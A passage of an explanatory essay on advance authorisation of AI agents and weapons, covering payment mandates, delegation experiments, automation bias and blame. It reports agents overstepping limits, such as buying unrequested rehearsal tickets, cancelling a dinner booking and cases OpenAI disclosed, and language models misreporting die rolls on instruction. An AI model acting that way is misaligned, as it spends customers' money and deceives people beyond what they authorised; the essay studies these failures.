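| Scope | Two seats for the city orchestra's concert on Saturday 12 June |
| Price limit | £120 in total |
| Expiry | Noon on Friday 11 June |
| Signature | The customer's, made with a key stored on their phone |

This order is better than the one Quoine gave its software because it has a maximum price and an end date. Under the scheme, the agent also writes out its understanding of the request in plain language, so the customer can correct it before signing. A seller who is unsure what the customer wants can insist that they return and confirm.

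### When an agent reads too much into an instruction

The number 10 in B2C2's software needed no interpretation, but a language model has to interpret words, and it may read them more broadly than their author meant. Suppose the concert has sold out, but the orchestra is selling seats for its open rehearsal that morning at £55 each, and the agent buys two. The rehearsal is on the right day, the price is under the limit, the mandate has not expired and the signature is genuine. One could also call the rehearsal a concert. But the customer wanted an evening out, and would say that they never authorised the purchase.

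The written summary would not have helped, because it would have read "two seats for the orchestra's concert", and the customer would have signed it. The two readings led to different results only when the concert sold out. Patients have the same problem with living wills, except that a doctor will usually notice when they are unsure about the wording, while an agent may simply pick a reading and pay.

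An agent can also misread what it may do to complete a task. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to do more than anyone had meant to allow. When making a purchase, an agent told to make sure that a customer gets to a concert might cancel a clashing dinner booking. People leave such limits unstated because another person would take them for granted. An employee told to finish a report by tonight, whatever it takes, would not normally conclude that they may break into a colleague's desk.

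The Singapore test is hard to apply here. A court could ask Boonen why he had programmed a price of 10 bitcoin, but nobody programmed the purchase of rehearsal tickets. The customer wrote a sentence, the developer trained a general model, and neither had the rehearsal in mind. The agent might choose differently if it ran again. The majority confined their reasoning to deterministic programs, and the trial judge had expected the law to develop for artificial intelligence that might be said to have "a mind of its own".

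The Model Law expressly covers such systems and would normally attribute the purchase to the customer, since the customer was using the agent to buy things. Article 8 might then release the customer, and the mandate could be useful evidence. A seller who received a mandate for the evening concert but accepted payment under it for the rehearsal could reasonably be expected to notice the difference. If the seller saw only a valid payment, the customer would probably have to rely on a refund policy or make a claim against the agent's provider, which the Model Law leaves to other rules. Contracts may fill part of this gap. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms that businesses could use, though the European Law Institute has not yet approved them.

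It would be better to prevent the purchase, and some limits are much easier to enforce than others. A payment company can refuse any charge above £120 or after noon on Friday, however the agent has interpreted its instructions. Like the empty fuel tank that stops Wood's weapon, these limits don't depend on the software that might fail. Nobody can enforce "the orchestra's concert" this way, because someone or something has to decide what the words cover. The customer could name the seller and the exact event number, which would rule out the rehearsal, but also an identical concert that the orchestra had added on the same evening under a new number.

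Most shopping has a simpler remedy, because an absent customer can usually still answer a phone. The mandate could let the agent buy exactly what it describes, but require the agent to ask before accepting a substitute or changing anything else, such as the dinner booking. If the customer doesn't reply in time, they lose only the chance to see a concert.

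## Experiments on people who instruct machines in advance

Advance authorisation depends on people making good decisions before the machine acts. Researchers have tested whether they do, mostly by paying volunteers small sums to play simple games, either directly or through a machine. In some of these experiments people behaved better when they decided beforehand, and in others they behaved much worse.

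### Dividing money through a machine

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a prize, and if the other rejects the division, neither gets anything. The impunity game is the same, except that the proposer keeps their share even if the other player rejects the division. In *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (2018), De Melo, Marsella and Gratch had Americans recruited online play both games for tickets in a lottery with a $30 prize. Some played for themselves, and others programmed a simple agent that followed their instructions exactly.

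In the first experiment, 197 people each had 20 tickets to divide. Those who made the offer themselves gave away 6.4 tickets on average, while those who programmed an agent gave 7.2. The difference was real but small, accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation in offers after the researchers allowed for other factors. Volunteers offered a ticket less to an agent acting for somebody else than to a person, so machines did not make people more generous in general.

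In the second experiment, 198 people received a low offer of two or three tickets out of 20. Of those who answered directly, 62 per cent accepted, compared with 39 per cent of those who answered through an agent. People using an agent had to state beforehand how it should answer every possible offer.

A third experiment, with 300 people, separated the effect of using a machine from the effect of deciding in advance. One group again programmed an agent, and another filled in the same answers in advance without one. The acceptance rates were 45 and 46 per cent, against 60 per cent for people who answered on the spot. Deciding in advance evidently lowered acceptance, and using the machine made no further difference.

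De Melo and colleagues suggest that this is because planning makes people think in general terms. Someone who has just been offered two tickets need only ask whether two are better than none, but someone who has to set a response to every offer from zero to 20 needs a rule for where to draw the line, and a norm of fairness provides one. They also cite research suggesting that people give more weight to moral principles when they think about a situation abstractly or imagine it in the distant future.

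"Fairness" here includes turning down a bad deal even when that leaves one worse off. In a fourth experiment, 96 people negotiated the sale of some phones with a buyer whose stingy offers the researchers had scripted. Of those who programmed an agent, 23 per cent reached an agreement, compared with 44 per cent of those who negotiated directly. The programmers' final demands were also higher, at 484 points out of a possible 760, compared with 307 for the direct negotiators. Planning seems to have made people stick to a principle, which is less welcome when the principle is to answer every provocation than when it is to spare farmers. In another team's experiment that de Melo and colleagues cite, people who programmed agents took revenge slightly more often than people who played directly.

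### Does the decision have to be final?

The same three researchers published five further experiments in 2019, with 1,225 volunteers. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* reports that in the first, 96 Americans played in groups of four and chose ten times whether to run the air conditioning in a stationary car. Running it made the driver comfortable, but leaving it off was better for everyone. Half the participants made each choice as it came up, and half programmed the car beforehand. Those who programmed the car left the air conditioning off significantly more often.

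Gratch says in USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019) that this surprised the researchers, who had expected machines to make people more selfish, as human go-betweens sometimes do. Carne summarises the other four experiments in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*. The second supported the explanation that programming makes short-term rewards less prominent in people's minds. The third found the same effect when people could reprogram the car during the game, and the fifth found it in an abstract game with no cars. In the fourth, people adjusted their programs to how the other players behaved.

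De Melo, by then at the US Army Research Laboratory, gave the military example of a reconnaissance drone that could serve either its own squad's immediate needs or the larger platoon's mission. The experiments may well be relevant to that choice, but a soldier who helps the platoon is cooperating with their own side, which is different from showing restraint towards strangers in the drone's path.

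*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) suggests that delegation might also help because an agent can work as a commitment device, preventing its owner from giving in to temptation or retaliating halfway through. In the study's game, six players each started with 40 units of money and could put 0, 2 or 4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached 120, everyone kept what they had left. If not, they had a 90 per cent chance of losing it.

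Of the 12 groups who played for themselves, 8 reached the target, compared with 20 of the 23 groups who chose or customised agents to play for them. With so few groups, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in favour of delegation about one time in six.

If the benefit comes from commitment, it depends partly on being unable to contact the machine and change the order, but if it comes from planning, people can keep the power to intervene without losing it. The 2019 experiment in which people could reprogram the car supports the planning explanation, so these studies give no reason to make a weapon impossible to recall.

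These experiments give some reason to care about a planner's starting point. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* also found more cooperation when people programmed a vehicle in advance. When the system made the decisions and people could modify them, those whose system started out more cooperative ended up more cooperative themselves. If commanders treat a template in the same way, whoever writes the standard version of Devitt's directive will influence many later directives.

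People also don't always use the power to intervene well. In *Willingness to take responsibility*, a survey about imaginary accidents, people were more likely to take over from a self-driving car when it was about to sacrifice them than when it was about to sacrifice pedestrians.

### Cheating through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) report the most discouraging results, in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. They paid volunteers one cent for each spot they reported over ten rolls of a die. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest volunteer earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

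In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine to report for them in one of three ways. The second study had 801 participants, and those with a machine available could choose whether to use it. About half did, and their honesty followed the same pattern.

| How the volunteer reported | Honest volunteers |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll personally | About 95% |
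| Told the machine which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of example reports to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain this by the discomfort of seeing oneself as a cheat. Turning a dial towards profit lets a person ask for more money and leave the misreporting to the machine, without having to spell out the lie in a rule such as "if the die shows 1, report 6".

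The figure for the dial probably exaggerates the difference. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, so a random choice would have counted as honest 14 per cent of the time. Some volunteers may have thought a middle setting was a reasonable compromise. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest, so the classification can't explain the whole effect.

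### How both results can be true

De Melo's volunteers mostly stated what should happen in each case, and the agent did it, as with the explicit rules in the die-roll study. They had no dial that would let them pursue selfish ends without spelling out what the agent should do. This helps to explain why they did not behave like the people who set vague goals, but it doesn't explain why a quarter of the people who wrote explicit rules cheated, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected either.

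Different kinds of temptation may explain the rest. A driver in a hot car wants relief now, and that wish is weaker when the driver is planning the trip. The extra 25 cents from the die rolls are worth the same whenever a person decides to take them, so planning ahead doesn't make them less tempting. Planning may even make cheating easier, because a person sets the rules once instead of telling ten separate lies. The studies also differ in who loses out. De Melo's volunteers believed they were dealing with other players, while people who cheated on the die rolls took money from the researchers.

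Unlike de Melo's third experiment, the study by Köbis and colleagues had no group that wrote down its reports in advance without a machine, so one can't tell how much of the fall from 95 to 75 per cent came from using a machine and how much from deciding early.

Training a machine doesn't always bring out dishonesty. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool had people train an AI by accepting or rejecting offers in the ultimatum game, and the participants gave up money to make it fair. They taught the AI through their own decisions, whereas the die-roll volunteers picked a set of examples that already contained the lies.

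The lesson for someone drafting an order is to be most specific where they would most like to be vague. Suppose a commander set a drone's software with a dial that ran from "avoid civilian harm" to "maximise enemy losses". The commander could turn it two notches towards enemy losses without deciding to attack a tank parked beside an occupied house. A form with the question "Tank within 50 metres of an occupied building: attack or hold?" would force the commander to decide and would record the answer for later readers. No form can list every case, but it can include the ones that a commander under pressure would prefer not to think about.

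Instructions in ordinary sentences seem to work more like rules than like the dial. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words for a human and for an AI language model. They said that about 25 per cent of their instructions asked for some cheating, and they did not ask for significantly more cheating from the machine than from the human. In a fourth study, about declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, participants asked for slightly more cheating from the machine. They wanted it to declare 82.9 per cent of the income on average, compared with 85 per cent for a human.

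### Who refuses a bad order?

Language models carried out instructions to cheat more often than people did. Köbis and colleagues gave participants' instructions to 975 other people in the die-roll study and 869 in the tax study, and paid them for complying. Across the two studies, they carried out about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible. Without extra warnings, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98 per cent of such instructions in the die-roll study, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79 per cent. In the tax study, the models complied about 60 per cent of the time.

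The researchers then tried adding warnings. A general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness had little effect on most of the models. The most effective warning was an outright ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instruction. GPT-4 responded well to every warning, but in the die-roll study the other three models still mostly cheated when given any warning weaker than the ban. All four models are now old, so the percentages are little guide to current ones. The finding that a specific ban in the instruction works better than a general principle is worth retesting on newer models.

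When an army replaces a subordinate with a machine that simply complies, it loses someone who could refuse a bad order. A soldier told to fire on a crowd may refuse, and many of the volunteers refused to cheat even though it cost them money. If nobody between the commander and the target can refuse, someone has to check for bad instructions before the machine leaves. A second officer with the power to reject the order would restore part of that safeguard, but could review only the order itself, not the situations the machine later meets.

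### People who approve a machine's proposals

Approving each action at the time has its own weakness, because people may trust the machine too much. This automation bias seems to have contributed to the Tornado's loss. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, examine it in accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and American air defences, and warn that it can erode a user's ability to control an AI system. That supports Wood's claim that approving each strike can weaken control, but a collection of accidents can't show how often people defer to machines when they shouldn't.

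Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports an experiment on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or wholly obscured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice from a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described some advisers as extensively tested and trained and others as still in testing, and randomly varied whether the advice was right or wrong.

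People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This understates the adviser's influence, because advice that is right at random should contradict a person's first answer only about half the time. If people switched only when contradicted, they switched in nearly half of those cases. They did so despite having committed to an answer first, which one might expect to protect them against automation bias.

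Switching to the AI's answer may have been sensible, however. In five practice rounds with clear pictures and no time limit, the average person got 2.65 right, barely better than chance. Those who got all five right later switched about 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in for the junior personnel who would do this task, but trained personnel would surely do better than chance and so have more reason to trust their own judgement.

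People also deferred to human advisers. They followed the human analyst more often than the AI when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, but followed the AI more often when the adviser was still in testing. An operator who stops deferring to software may defer to a colleague instead, as the officers on the Vincennes did.

People with middling familiarity with AI were the most likely to switch in response to its advice. After allowing for other differences, their chance of switching was 29 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for the least familiar and 22 per cent for the most familiar. More knowledge also seems to have helped people tell good advice from bad. Among those who had done poorly in practice, about half of the changes were correct for people who knew least about AI, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those who knew most.

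Horowitz (2026) has since argued that automation bias should become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. The survey only partly supports this, because people with a little familiarity deferred more than people with none. A short introductory course could therefore leave soldiers more trusting than no course would. The survey also compared different people at one time rather than following the same people as they learned. People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience with one system, as Patriot crews apparently did after the Gulf War.

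Perry World House's commentary *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main danger of military AI is people's over-reliance on it rather than autonomy itself. But people can also over-rely on a machine when deciding to send it out.

### Shifting the blame

People may also delegate because they expect to escape blame. Fernández Domingos and colleagues review an experiment by Bartling and Fischbacher in which players could punish someone for dividing money unfairly. The threat of punishment made people more willing to let a delegate divide the money, since the delegate could then be punished instead. De Melo and colleagues cite a similar finding that consumers are less angry about a drug company's steep price rise when it comes through an intermediary.

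If the public reacts to autonomous weapons in the same way, a commander might face less anger for a strike by a machine than for the same strike by a pilot, but there are reasons to doubt that it would. The delegates in these studies were people or firms, which others can punish, whereas blaming a drone achieves nothing. The public may therefore blame the commander, the manufacturer or the government instead. People's reactions to a rise in the price of a drug are also a poor guide to how they would react to a strike that kills a family.

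Operators may also blame themselves. According to research by Chong and colleagues, cited by Horowitz and Kahn, people often wrongly blame themselves for bad results and so keep relying on an AI that is performing poorly. Elish's moral crumple zone concerns blame that others place on the nearest human, whereas these operators blame themselves before anyone else does.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares advance authorisation directly with live approval of force. The games compare people who decide early with people who act for themselves, and nobody in Horowitz and Kahn's survey could set rules beforehand. Most of the volunteers were ordinary members of the public, and none could gain more than 25 cents by cheating on the die rolls. Officers make choices that affect other people's lives, and they are trained, work under orders and may face an inquiry. Those pressures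 might make them more careful than the volunteers, or more anxious to keep their instructions vague.

A simulator would allow a fairer test. One group of officers would set the area, hours and permitted targets for an attack and then lose contact with the weapon. A second group would have perhaps 20 seconds to approve or refuse each strike the software proposed. Both groups would face the same simulated hour, and researchers would count the civilians hit and the tanks missed. They could then describe the worst mistakes to members of the public and ask whom they blamed.

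The researchers would also have to vary how much changed after the first group gave its orders. If the road stayed empty, as the officers in that group expected, they would probably do at least as well as the second group, who approved strikes in a hurry. If refugees arrived halfway through, only the second group could respond, and the experiment would measure how often they noticed in time.
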